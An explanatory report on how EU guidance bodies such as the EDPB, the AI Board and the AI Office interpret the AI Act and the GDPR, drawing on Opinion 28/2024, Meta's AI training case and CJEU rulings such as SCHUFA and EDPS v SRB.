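# What interpretive guidance bodies can and cannot do for AI safety compliance

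## What are interpretive guidance bodies, and what gaps do they fill?

Interpretive guidance bodies are committees and offices that publish official readings of a law, or advise on such readings, without adding legal duties. Their members often include regulators from several countries. The best-known example in the European Union is the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a committee of the national authorities that enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law since May 2018. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, brought more of these bodies, including the AI Board and the AI Office. The documents these bodies produce, mostly guidelines and opinions, are called guidance. Lawyers class guidance as soft law, meaning official rules or statements that influence behaviour but are not binding.

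Guidance matters because a company can read an entire law and still not know whether it complies. For example, *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, lists CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses, so a company that makes it has to meet the Act's main duties. One of these concerns the risk that remains after the company has taken its precautions. Under Article 9(5), that risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", according to the July 2026 consolidated wording on the Commission's *Article 9* page.

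Suppose the company tests its software and finds that it rejects qualified applicants over fifty more often than equally qualified younger ones. Engineers retrain the model, and the gap shrinks from five percentage points to two. Article 9 sets no numerical threshold for deciding whether the company may sell the product with the remaining gap. It doesn't assign that decision to anyone, so presumably the company judges first and a regulator judges later, perhaps after a complaint. It also doesn't establish whether the cost of more retraining or the software's usefulness to employers counts.

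Legal scholars have proposed several tests for when a company may stop reducing risk. Under a cost-benefit test, it may stop once a further precaution would cost more than the harm it prevents. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* ties acceptable risk to a test from safety regulation, "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually requires a company to continue until the cost is out of proportion to the gain. Under EU medical device law, a device's benefit to patients counts in favour of tolerating its risks. If more retraining would cost €300,000 and bring the gap from two points to one and a half, the company might be free to stop under one test and have to pay under another. A strict regulator could go further, because Article 9 requires providers (the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market) to design risks out "in as far as technically feasible",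 which can be read as ruling out cost altogether.

### Why legislators leave terms open

The AI Act's use of the word "acceptable" for risk is partly a compromise. The Commission's 2021 draft would have made providers reduce risks "as far as possible". The European Parliament wanted an explicit reference to reasonableness in the passage on acceptable risk. The final text has neither, so negotiators who disagreed about how much safety to require could all vote for it.

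Legislators also cannot foresee the technology. Article 5 of the AI Act is a closed list of banned practices, which makes it clearer than Article 9 but means it becomes outdated sooner. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the list in July 2026, two years after the Act was adopted, to ban AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent. Such systems had spread in the meantime. Even this narrow ban contains an open term, because the drafters could not know what the best safeguards would be in 2028. Where a system was not built to produce such images but foreseeably could, its provider complies if it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The preamble gives examples, such as training a model to refuse requests and filtering its output, and ties adequacy to the state of the art.

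The law also has to cover very different systems. Article 9 applies to CV sorting, exam scoring, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery. Any error rate that made sense for a surgical robot would be arbitrary for a recruitment tool, and a law that set a separate figure for every product would be long and soon out of date.

### Four kinds of gap

Open terms leave four kinds of gaps: unclear words, missing numbers, missing test methods, and unsettled choices between values. Each kind takes different skills to fill, so a body that is good at filling one may be poorly suited to filling another.

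An unclear term leaves a company unsure whether a rule covers its case. For example, an AI system counts as high-risk if it serves as a safety component of certain regulated products, but the European Parliament and Council acknowledged in 2026 that the original definition of "safety component" did not let providers work out whether they had one. The new definition covers components that are intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. It excludes software used only for convenience or performance optimisation, unless a malfunction would be dangerous. Legislators clarified this term themselves, but guidance also commonly provides definitions and worked examples.

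Missing numbers are harder to supply. Under Article 9(8), providers test their systems against "probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose". Providers have to choose these thresholds themselves, such as a maximum error rate. Anyone who wanted to set them centrally would have to pick a figure for each use and defend it against those who find it too lax or too strict.

Even an agreed limit is of little use without an agreed way to measure it. If two percentage points were the official limit for the recruitment software, the company would still need to know which applicants to test it on, how many, and who decides that two candidates are equally qualified. A system can meet some of the many statistical definitions of fairness and fail others, so a company may be tempted to choose the one that makes its product look best. The duty in Article 9(8) to define metrics in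 advance stops a company from choosing after it has seen the results, but not from choosing a convenient metric at the start.

The last kind of gap is an unsettled choice between values. Under Article 9(4), risk measures should achieve "an appropriate balance" in fulfilling the Act's requirements, but some of the aims to be balanced conflict. To find out whether its software disadvantages an ethnic minority, the company may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which is among the most protected data in EU law. The 2026 amendment settled part of this conflict. Its new Article 4a lets providers process such data to detect and correct bias where strictly necessary and on six conditions, including that they delete the data once they have corrected the bias. It remains open how much accuracy or privacy to give up for how much fairness. Measurement can't answer that question, and it is debatable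 whether a committee of officials should.

### Guidelines, opinions, decisions, codes and standards

Five kinds of document help to fill these gaps, and they differ in legal force.

| Document | What it is | Who must obey it |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline | A general text on how the EDPB or the Commission reads a provision | No one |
| Opinion | A committee's answer to a particular question or its view of a particular draft | No one directly |
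| Binding decision | An EDPB ruling under Article 65 GDPR that settles a dispute between national authorities | The authorities concerned, which then address their own decisions to the company |
| Code of practice | Commitments that companies may sign up to in order to show that they meet certain AI Act duties | No one; signing is voluntary |
| Harmonised standard | A technical standard, written at the Commission's request, whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal | No one; a company may comply by other means |

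Non-binding guidance can still have some legal effect. An EDPB opinion on a question of general application, issued under Article 64(2) of the GDPR, does not bind national authorities, but an authority that departs from it can face a binding decision. Under the amended Article 99 of the AI Act, member states take the European Commission's guidelines into account when they set and enforce penalties. The Commission addressed its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* to the competent authorities as well as to providers and deployers.

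Codes of practice and harmonised standards are both optional and technical, but companies gain different things by following them. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. A code of practice carries no such presumption, although a provider may rely on one that the European Commission has found adequate. The Commission says that it and the AI Board have so far approved two codes in this way, one for general-purpose AI models (models able to perform a wide range of tasks) and one for labelling AI-generated content.

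### The Article 29 Working Party and the EDPB

European data protection has had a guidance body since the 1990s. Article 29 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, the GDPR's predecessor, created the Article 29 Working Party. It had one representative from each national data protection authority, one for the EU's own institutions, and one from the Commission, which also supplied the secretariat. The Working Party could adopt opinions and recommendations on its own initiative, by simple majority of the authorities. It was only advisory and could not overrule a national authority.

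The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced the Article 29 Working Party when the GDPR began to apply in May 2018. Its members are the heads of the national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU institutions. The Commission attends without a vote. Under Articles 64, 65 and 70 of the GDPR, the EDPB issues guidelines, recommendations and best practices, gives opinions, and settles disputes between authorities by binding decision. The power to make binding decisions was new, as the Working Party had been advisory. National authorities still conduct the investigations and impose the fines.

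The EDPB is small for a body with this reach. *Clarity in action*, its annual report for 2025, gives a budget of €8.823 million and 47 support staff, who are employed by the EDPS but work exclusively on the instructions of the EDPB's chair. The budget also covers meetings, translation and litigation. In 2025 the secretariat organised more than 500 meetings, led the drafting of 21 opinions and contributed to eight more, while the EDPB was a party to 15 cases before the EU courts. Officials from the national authorities also do much of the work in subgroups. Isabelle Vereecken, who heads the secretariat, said in the report that staffing no longer matches the workload. Heads of office often say this, but the figures give her claim some support, and the budget authorities granted extra posts for 2026.

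### The bodies under the AI Act

The AI Act divides comparable work among four bodies. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, is the only one with executive power. It drafts the AI Act guidelines and supervises general-purpose AI models. Since the 2026 amendment, it is also solely responsible for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. In those cases it can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose fines. The amendment entitles it to "adequate resources" but doesn't specify an amount.

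The AI Board, the committee of the member states, described itself in its rules of procedure as an independent advisory group (European Artificial Intelligence Board, 2024). Each state has one vote, and the Board seeks consensus before it resorts to a simple majority. It may issue opinions at the Commission's request or on its own initiative. The EDPS, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway take part as observers without a vote. The AI Office has no vote either, but under the 2024 rules it convenes the meetings, drafts the agenda, chairs the sub-groups and writes the minutes. It normally sends members the documents seven days before a meeting, which gives national ministries little time to form a view on a technical draft.

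The Board met ten times between September 2024 and November 2026. At the tenth meeting, on 18 November, it endorsed new rules of procedure, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). Members will now elect the chair for two years; until now the chair has rotated among member states, at first every six months. The next meeting, expected in early March 2027, will be the first under the new rules. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU AI regulators' body set for staged reform*, had reported that an election might come as soon as December 2025. A chair who stays for two years has more time to learn the files, which may matter in a committee whose papers the Commission's staff prepare.

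The remaining two bodies are made up of experts, whom the Commission appointed in mid-2026 for two-year terms. The Scientific Panel consists of 60 independent experts who advise on general-purpose models, systemic risks and evaluation methods, according to the ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). On paper, it is the body best equipped to help with missing test methods. The Advisory Forum has 174 members, chosen from more than 700 applicants in industry, academia and civil society, who write opinions when the Board or the Commission asks for them, according to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum* page. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Forum elected its two co-chairs only on 16 November 2026, one from a civil society organisation and one from a Portuguese AI company.

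### Who writes the guidelines

The most important difference between the two systems is who issues the guidelines. The EDPB writes, votes on and publishes its own, and the Commission has no vote on them, whereas under the AI Act the Commission writes and issues them. Under the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 96* page, the Commission "shall develop guidelines" on the Act's practical implementation and, when issuing them, "shall involve the Board". The subjects include the high-risk requirements in Articles 8 to 15 (and so the duty to reach acceptable risk), the banned practices, and the definition of an AI system. Member states can ask for an update, but the Commission decides whether one is necessary. A majority of the Board could object to a draft in an opinion but could not stop its publication.

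In this respect the AI Board is closer to the old Article 29 Working Party than to the EDPB. It is advisory, the Commission provides its secretariat, and from 2027 it will have an elected chair with a two-year term, as the Working Party had. It is weaker in one way, because its opinions exist alongside another body's guidelines, while the Working Party's opinions were the main official guidance on the law of their day. Its members also vote on behalf of their states, whereas data protection authorities are by law independent of their governments.

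One argument for the Commission's role is that it can write guidance without bargaining over each sentence with 27 regulators, and its AI Office has technical staff that many national authorities lack. But national authorities will enforce most of the high-risk duties, applying guidance they did not write. They may also publish their own advice, taking that of the Commission and the Board into account "as appropriate". The Commission also both interprets the duties of general-purpose model providers and investigates those providers.

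The EDPB adopted its first joint guidelines with the Commission in October 2025. They cover the relationship between the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large online platforms. The EDPB planned to publish a second joint set, on the AI Act and data protection law, in 2026.

### When the AI Act applies

The AI Act takes effect in stages, and the 2026 amendment moved several of them. The main dates, from the amendment and from the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, are these:

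- 2 February 2025: general provisions and the first eight bans
- 2 August 2025: duties for general-purpose AI models, governance rules and most penalties
- 2 August 2026: most remaining rules, including transparency duties
- 2 December 2026: the ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material
- 2 December 2027: duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring
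- 2 August 2028: duties for systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device

The maker of the CV software therefore has until December 2027 to work out what "acceptable" means. Legislators postponed the original deadline of August 2026 partly because standards and guidance were late. If the company puts its software on the market before the new deadline, Article 9 will apply to it only once the design changes significantly. If that software is meant for public authorities, however, the company must comply by August 2030.

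## How does non-binding guidance change what companies do?

The EDPB addresses its opinions to national data protection authorities, and companies don't have to obey them. The opinions can still affect companies within months. Typically, an authority asks a question, the EDPB adopts an answer, and authorities use that answer in their investigations. Lawyers and auditors have to predict what investigators will ask, so they turn the answer into advice and checklists. Business customers then copy the checklists into the contracts and questionnaires they send to suppliers.

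Bolognini, Bonetti and Guarnieri (2025), in *The "Super-Powers" of the European Data Protection Board*, argue that the EDPB's positions immediately affect authorities' decisions and act as soft law for companies. They object to this because they think the EDPB ends up doing the work of policymakers. They make a legal argument and do not measure company behaviour, so evidence of how guidance changes that behaviour has to come from particular cases and surveys.

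### Why authorities follow an opinion

Under Article 64(2) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), any national authority, the EDPB's chair or the Commission may ask the EDPB for an opinion on a matter that is of general application or affects more than one member state. The EDPB adopts its opinion by simple majority within eight weeks, or fourteen if the question is complex, and does not issue a second opinion on the same matter. In 2024 it used this procedure for AI models and for "consent or pay", the practice of making users either accept tracking or pay a fee.

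Article 65(1)(c) of the GDPR puts pressure on any national authority that "does not follow the opinion of the Board issued under Article 64". Suppose an opinion rules out a certain use of customer data and one authority plans to allow it anyway. Any other authority concerned, or the Commission, may refer the matter to the EDPB, which must then adopt a binding decision. For the first two months, this requires a two-thirds majority. If the members can't reach one, a simple majority is enough in the following two weeks, and the chair breaks a tie. The national authority may not decide the matter in the meantime, and afterwards it has a month to issue a final decision based on the EDPB's.

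Adopting an opinion also takes a simple majority, so the members who voted for it can impose it on a dissenting authority in under three months without winning over anyone else. An authority that expects to lose has little reason to start a dispute.

Article 64(7) requires authorities to take "utmost account" of an opinion and to tell the chair within two weeks whether they will follow it. The European Union's legislators wrote that paragraph for authorities that submit a draft decision of their own, such as a set of standard contract clauses, and wrote no equivalent for general opinions. The EDPB has filled the gap by telling authorities to take utmost account of those too. *The EDPB Consistency Opinion 28/2024 on AI models* (Jambert and De Cicco, 2025), a presentation by two members of the EDPB's secretariat, names a possible binding decision as the consequence of not doing so. Bolognini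 and colleagues class general opinions as binding, but that overstates the position, because nobody is under an obligation until the EDPB decides a specific case.

The EDPB can also issue binding decisions when authorities disagree over a draft decision in a cross-border case. The EDPB (2025) limited its guidelines on binding decisions to those disputes, and its decision in a Belgian case, published by the EDPB (2026), concerned one. Article 65(1)(c) probably does more as a threat than as a procedure. The threat is stronger when an opinion rules a practice out, because departures are easy to spot, but when an opinion lists a dozen factors for authorities to weigh case by case, almost any outcome can pass as following it.

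### When is a trained model anonymous?

The EDPB's best-known opinion on AI, *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), is of the looser type. It answers four questions about AI models trained on personal data. The Irish authority asked them in September 2024, when national authorities had no common position, and the EDPB answered in December. The Irish authority supervises many of the largest technology companies because they have their EU headquarters in Ireland.

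The Irish authority first asked whether a finished model counts as personal data. If a model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to it, and whoever runs it needs no legal basis for holding it. The EDPB concluded that models are not always anonymous. Although they store parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training, rather than copies of documents, people can sometimes extract training data from the parameters or get it by asking the model questions. The EDPB also concluded that a model cannot be anonymous if its purpose is to provide personal data, such as one that a developer has tuned on someone's voice recordings to mimic them.

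For other models, the EDPB's test requires that the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model be insignificant, and that the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident, be insignificant too. An authority judges both by the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, which depends on cost, time, available technology and who has access.

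If the maker of the CV-sorting software trained it on 200,000 old job applications and says the model is anonymous, an authority would ask how the company chose the applications and whether it removed names and addresses. It would also ask about techniques such as differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence a model. The authority would then look at how the model performed in tests against attacks. A standard one is membership inference, which tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The EDPB warned that passing a test is evidence only of resistance to the attacks tested. It also allowed authorities to expect less testing of a model that only employees can reach than of one that anybody can download.

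The company has to supply this evidence. If its documents do not convince the authority, the authority can find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, without having to extract a CV. That gives companies a strong reason to keep the kinds of records the EDPB listed, even though the EDPB said that the list is neither prescriptive nor exhaustive and that no item on it is conclusive. The opinion clarifies a term and points to test methods but sets no number for "insignificant", so two authorities could disagree about the same test results.

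### Legitimate interest and its three steps

A model that is not anonymous needs a legal basis, and so does the training. Developers can rarely ask for consent from everyone whose posts or web pages they use. Many rely instead on legitimate interest, one of the GDPR's six legal bases. It allows a company to process data for its own purposes if people's rights do not outweigh them. The EDPB confirmed that AI developers can use this basis if they pass a three-step test.

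The company first identifies its interest, which must be lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. Building a chatbot to help users can qualify, and so can detecting fraud. Second, its use of personal data must be necessary. If the company could reach its aim with a model that does not involve personal data, it does not need the data. Even if it needs some, an authority will ask whether it needs that much.

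The last step is to balance the company's interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned. Much depends on whether they could reasonably expect the company to use their data this way. Relevant facts include whether they made the data public, have any relationship with the company, and know that the data is online. The EDPB added that a company can't create such an expectation just by mentioning AI training in its privacy policy.

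If the balance tips against the company, it can add mitigating measures to shift it back. Only measures beyond what the GDPR already requires count as extra. The EDPB's examples include:

- letting people opt out before training starts, without having to give a reason
- leaving a reasonable time between collecting the data and using it
- replacing names and email addresses with invented ones
- skipping websites that object to automated collection
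- filtering the model's output for personal data

The EDPB's list of measures is optional too, but a company planning a training run can read it as a guide to what an investigator will look for. The authority can also ask why the company did not take a measure on the list.

### What follows from unlawful training

The Irish authority's last question was about models that a company had trained without a valid legal basis. The EDPB replied that authorities can fine the company, order it to delete some or all of the training data and, where proportionate, order it to delete the model. When they judge proportionality, they may consider whether retraining would solve the problem.

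How a legal breach in training affects later use of a model depends on what the model contains and who runs it. If the same company uses a model that still holds personal data, an authority decides case by case how far the breach affects that use. If the company has made the model truly anonymous, the breach should not affect its later operation, although the authority can still punish the company for the training. This gives developers a reason to anonymise their models and authorities a reason to check claims of anonymity closely.

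When a company deploys a model that another company developed and that still holds personal data, the EDPB expects it to have checked that the developer did not train the model unlawfully. The check should cover where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement, and it should be more thorough where the risks are greater. Although the opinion is addressed to regulators, it gives an employer that buys the CV software a reason to ask the maker for evidence about its training data and to seek a contractual promise about it. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to declare that they comply with EU data protection law, but the EDPB said that such a declaration may not settle whether the model was trained lawfully.

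Law firms also told their clients about the opinion. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* lists subjects that the EDPB left out but that are important for developers, such as sensitive data and automated decisions. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* explains that legitimate interest cannot be the default legal basis. A company that asks its lawyers whether it may train a model will therefore hear about the opinion even if no authority has contacted it.

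### Meta's training on user posts

The clearest test of the opinion so far is the case of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In March 2024 Meta told the Irish authority that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adult users in the EU. Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta's AI training model* reported that users were to have until 26 June to opt out. The Irish authority raised concerns, supported by its counterpart in Hamburg, and Meta paused the plan in June. The request for the opinion followed in September.

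After the EDPB answered, Meta reassessed its plan and sent new documents to the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC). Other authorities commented, and the DPC made recommendations. According to the *DPC statement on Meta AI* (21 May 2025), Meta then gave users longer notice and a simpler objection form that worked inside the apps and across Europe. It also used de-identification and filters on both the training data and the output, and updated its legitimate interest assessment. Training was due to start on 27 May.

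Most of these changes match measures on the EDPB's list, but they can't all be credited to the opinion. Meta had paused before the EDPB received the question, because the authority that could fine it had objected. By May 2025 the objection form had been available for more than a year, and Meta had already notified users in 2024. Ireland's Data Protection Commission presented the improvements as the result of its own requests. The opinion probably set the terms on which Meta could resume and let the Irish authority accept the plan with less risk that other authorities would object.

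Meta also kept the central feature of its plan, using posts unless users objected. The opinion made that defensible by treating an opt-out as a safeguard and not requiring consent. Regulators still reacted differently. In *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, Barczentewicz read the Irish statement as implying no objection, and noted that the Hamburg authority had then sent Meta a hearing letter. Malta's regulator told users that the plan raised serious concerns (IDPC, *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training*, 2025). A court in Cologne refused to stop the plan.

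The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information told users in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that an objection applies only to future training, because nobody can yet remove the influence of data from a finished model. Someone who objected in June 2025 was therefore too late for any data Meta had already used. The Irish authority required Meta to report by October 2025 on how well its safeguards were working.

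### Recommendations 01/2020 and data transfers

An older example concerns sending personal data outside Europe. In July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield, an arrangement under which thousands of American companies received data from the EU. Companies could still use standard contractual clauses, which are model contracts approved by the Commission. But the court held that a company exporting data had to check whether the destination country's laws, including those on surveillance, undermined the protection in the contract. If they did, the company had to add safeguards or stop the transfer.

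Few companies knew how to do that. A firm that used an American payroll service suddenly had to form a view on US intelligence law. The EDPB responded with its Recommendations 01/2020, which it published in draft in November 2020 and finalised in June 2021. They set out six steps:

1. Map the company's transfers.
2. Identify the legal tool behind each one, such as standard contractual clauses.
3. Assess whether law and practice in the destination country make that tool ineffective.
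4. Choose extra safeguards if necessary.
5. Take any formal steps that those safeguards require.
6. Review the assessment at intervals.

The EDPB also worked through examples. An encrypted backup can be acceptable if the keys stay in Europe. The EDPB could not think of a technical measure that would work when a cloud provider must read unencrypted data in a country whose authorities have excessive powers of access. Such examples give a company more to act on than a general instruction to assess risk. The final version was more flexible than the draft because it let companies consider whether authorities in the destination country applied a troubling law in practice.

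The third step became known as a transfer impact assessment. The GDPR does not contain the phrase, but companies that send data abroad now commonly do these assessments, and consultants sell templates for them. The obligation came from the court's binding judgment and the Commission's new standard clauses of June 2021, not from Article 65(1)(c), which covers opinions under Article 64 but not recommendations. Anyone who signed the clauses took on a contractual duty to document the assessment and show it to an authority on request, and the EDPB had published the most detailed instructions for fulfilling that duty.

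Regulators then imposed fines and prohibitions. In December 2021 the Austrian authority found that a website's use of Google Analytics broke the transfer rules, and it rejected the extra safeguards Google relied on. In May 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta €1.2 billion over transfers to the United States. The recommendations are therefore good evidence that guidance can determine how companies comply, but poor evidence that guidance alone can make them comply.

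It is unclear whether the assessments protect anyone. Data protection professionals surveyed for noyb's *Evidence-Based GDPR Optimisation* (2026) reported a relevant but not extreme workload from the transfer rules and saw little benefit in them for the people whose data is transferred. noyb, an Austrian campaign group, had no obvious interest in producing this finding, since its founder, Max Schrems, brought the case against the Privacy Shield.

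### Do companies respond to guidance or to fines?

One objection is that companies follow only the guidance that somebody enforces. The *DPO survey* that noyb published in January 2024 offers some support for this. Of the more than 1,000 data protection professionals who responded, 74% said that an authority would find significant violations at an average company. By then, the GDPR had applied for more than five years and the EDPB had issued dozens of guidelines. About two-thirds said that a fine against their own company would push its decision-makers towards compliance, and about six in ten said the same of fines against other companies.

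These are opinions about what would influence managers, not observations of what did. noyb also has a stake in the answer, because it files complaints and wants authorities to fine more. But the respondents were mostly insiders with no obvious reason to make their own profession look ineffective.

The later noyb survey asked what GDPR paperwork achieves, but did not repeat the question about fines. It ran for eleven days in July 2025 and drew 1,190 responses. noyb kept 510 after removing people who answered less than 75% of the questions or whose companies the GDPR does not cover. Among professionals at companies that decide how to use personal data, 82% said that risk assessments arrive at a predefined outcome. Of all respondents, 80.4% regarded the contracts that the GDPR requires between companies and their data processors as hardly enforceable and mere "paper compliance".

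noyb recruited respondents through its own newsletter and social media, most worked in organisations with at least 500 employees, and Ireland, Denmark and Germany were over-represented. The percentages may therefore be too high for European companies as a whole. Still, they point to a weakness that applies to Opinion 28/2024 as well. If most of what guidance produces is an assessment that a company writes about itself, the company can produce the document and change nothing else.

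The same respondents wanted more official guidance, provided it was specific. Of them, 83.3% supported a "whitelist" of permitted data uses and 91.1% wanted a "blacklist" of prohibited ones. Large majorities expected such lists to save a lot of work. The respondents also complained that big companies can turn vague wording to their advantage while small ones lack the resources to do so. The EDPB moved a little toward more specific guidance after a July 2025 meeting in Helsinki, when it promised templates, checklists and answers to common questions. It also planned a standard form for data protection impact assessments in 2026. Templates save time but, unlike a whitelist, don't tell a company whether its practice is lawful.

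The two cases suggest that the objection is largely right about motive. Meta paused because of an authority that could fine it, and transfer assessments spread because of a court judgment and a binding contract clause. Voluntary tools with little legal backing have done worse. Respondents to the noyb survey spent little time on the GDPR's codes of conduct and certification schemes and saw little benefit in them.

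Guidance helps a company that already has a reason to act decide what to do. A fine shows that a practice was unlawful, but often not which alternatives would have been acceptable. Meta could pause its training without an opinion, but to resume, it needed some idea of what authorities across Europe would accept. Enforcement also doesn't have to reach every company directly. If fines against others change behaviour, as most respondents to the 2024 survey thought, a few cases can give weight to guidance that thousands of companies read. Customers add to the pressure, since a company that buys a model may have to answer for failing to check it.

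Weaker evidence suggests that companies sometimes do more than the law demands. Among professionals in companies with fewer than 250 employees, 43% told noyb that they spend over a fifth of their time on records of data processing. Because the GDPR exempts some small organisations from keeping these records, noyb inferred that companies keep them even when they don't have to. But the exemption doesn't cover regular processing such as payroll, so many of these companies probably had to keep records anyway.

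For the maker of the CV software, the timing of enforcement therefore matters as much as the quality of the guidance. Until Article 9 of the AI Act applies to its product, a guideline on acceptable risk can affect the company only through its customers, its lawyers and its expectation of later inspections. Data protection law already applies, so the company has a more immediate reason to follow Opinion 28/2024.

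## How much weight do courts give to guidance?

A company that follows a guideline may still find that a court reads the law differently. National authorities have a strong reason to follow the EDPB because it can overrule them, but it cannot overrule judges. Anyone who receives a binding decision from an authority can challenge it in court. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has the final say on EU law and answers questions about it that national judges send.

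The basic rule on non-binding documents comes from the CJEU's *Salvatore Grimaldi v Fonds des maladies professionnelles* (1989). A Brussels labour tribunal, hearing Grimaldi's dispute with Belgium's occupational diseases fund, asked what effect it should give to two Commission recommendations from the 1960s, one of which proposed a European list of such diseases. The Court replied that a recommendation creates no rights that a person can rely on in a national court. But national courts are "bound to take them into consideration" when they decide disputes, especially where a recommendation sheds light on national law that implements it, or where it is meant to supplement binding EU rules.

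Judges must consider a relevant guideline, but they may decide otherwise if they find it unconvincing. Under *Grimaldi*, they must also check whether a document's content shows an intention to bind, whatever its title.

The recommendations in *Grimaldi* came from the Commission, which is an EU institution, unlike the EDPB. But in 2021 the CJEU applied the rule to a recommendation from the European Banking Authority, an EU agency, so national judges very probably have to give EDPB guidelines the same attention. The duty applies to national courts, while the CJEU can adopt a guideline's reading, reject it or not mention it.

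### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA case

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a "right" not to face solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them. For years it was unclear whether people had to invoke this right or whether the article was a prohibition. Under the first reading, the maker of the CV software could let it reject applicants automatically until one of them objected. Under the second, the company would need a justification before the software rejected anyone.

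The Article 29 Working Party chose the stricter reading in guidelines that it adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. It wrote that Article 22 is a general prohibition, which applies whether or not the person takes any action. Some scholars continued to read the article as a right to object.

According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the CJEU had its first opportunity to interpret the article in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*, which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and explained its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers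 made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse took SCHUFA's side, so she sued the authority.

On the disputed question, the judges agreed with the Working Party. They called Article 22 a "prohibition in principle" that applies without anyone having to invoke it individually. They relied on Advocate General Priit Pikamäe, one of the court's independent advisers, who propose answers before the judges decide. In an opinion published in March 2023 (CJEU, 2023), Pikamäe reasoned that the article's second paragraph lists exceptions in which automated decisions are allowed, such as explicit consent, and that this implies a general ban. Pikamäe also found support in the GDPR's preamble. Neither the judges nor Pikamäe cited the Working Party on this point.

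The guidelines may still have influenced the SCHUFA judges. Biltgen (2024), a CJEU judge who did not sit in the case, cited the guidelines in a speech on automated decision-making the following year. But the judges and the Working Party were interpreting the same text, so they could easily have reached the same conclusion independently.

The judges then went further than the Working Party had. In the guidelines' loan example, a decision is solely automated if an algorithm makes it and nobody meaningfully reviews the result, but not if a person decides whether to lend on the basis of an automatically produced profile. A company like SCHUFA could read this and feel safe, since it supplied a number and somebody at a bank decided. The Working Party had directed its warning that token human involvement would not count at the bank.

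The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself a decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

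This matters for recruitment because the GDPR's preamble names online recruitment without human intervention alongside automatic refusal of credit. Suppose the maker of the CV software scores applicants itself and sells the scores to employers, who reject nearly everyone below 60 points. After SCHUFA, the maker may be taking the decision and may owe applicants an explanation. The position is different if the maker only licenses software that employers run themselves.

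### Coded data and EDPS v SRB

In a later case, the CJEU rejected a view that European regulators had defended before it. The dispute was about pseudonymised data, meaning records where a code replaces a person's name and someone keeps the key separately. AI developers often train models on such records. As with trained models, the GDPR applies to the developer only if the records are personal data for that developer.

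In draft guidelines published in January 2025, the EDPB wrote that pseudonymised data remain personal even when different people hold the data and the key, if someone could combine the two by means reasonably likely to be used. On this approach, a developer that has no key and no way of getting one can still be handling personal data.

The CJEU was already considering the same question. In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, took over the rescue of Banco Popular in Spain. It later invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It received 23,822 comments, most of them duplicates, from 2,855 people, and sent 1,104 to the consultancy Deloitte, which had carried out the valuation. Each comment had a random 33-digit code, and only the SRB could link the codes to names.

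Five people complained that the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The EDPS, as supervisor of the EU institutions, found a breach but imposed no sanction. The General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled that finding in 2023, partly because the EDPS had not examined whether Deloitte could identify who had written the comments it received. The EDPS appealed, and the EDPB intervened on its side and the Commission on the SRB's, so the two main sources of European guidance on AI and data opposed each other in court.

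The EDPS argued that pseudonymised data are always personal, because a key exists somewhere. The EDPB warned that if they were not, a company could hand pseudonymised data to an outsider and the law would immediately stop applying to them, even if the outsider's use of them exposed people to serious risks. The outsider could then share them, publish them or send them abroad without restriction.

In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the CJEU refused to treat pseudonymised data as personal "in all cases and for every person". The comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters in other ways, such as by cross-checking the comments against other information.

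The judges based this mainly on the legislation, which defines personal data by whether a person is identifiable. That depends on which means of identification someone is reasonably likely to use, as in the EDPB's test for AI models. The test would be pointless if the existence of a key always made the data personal. The judges also pointed out that some duties, such as informing people about the use of their data, can't apply to a company that has no way of knowing who those people are.

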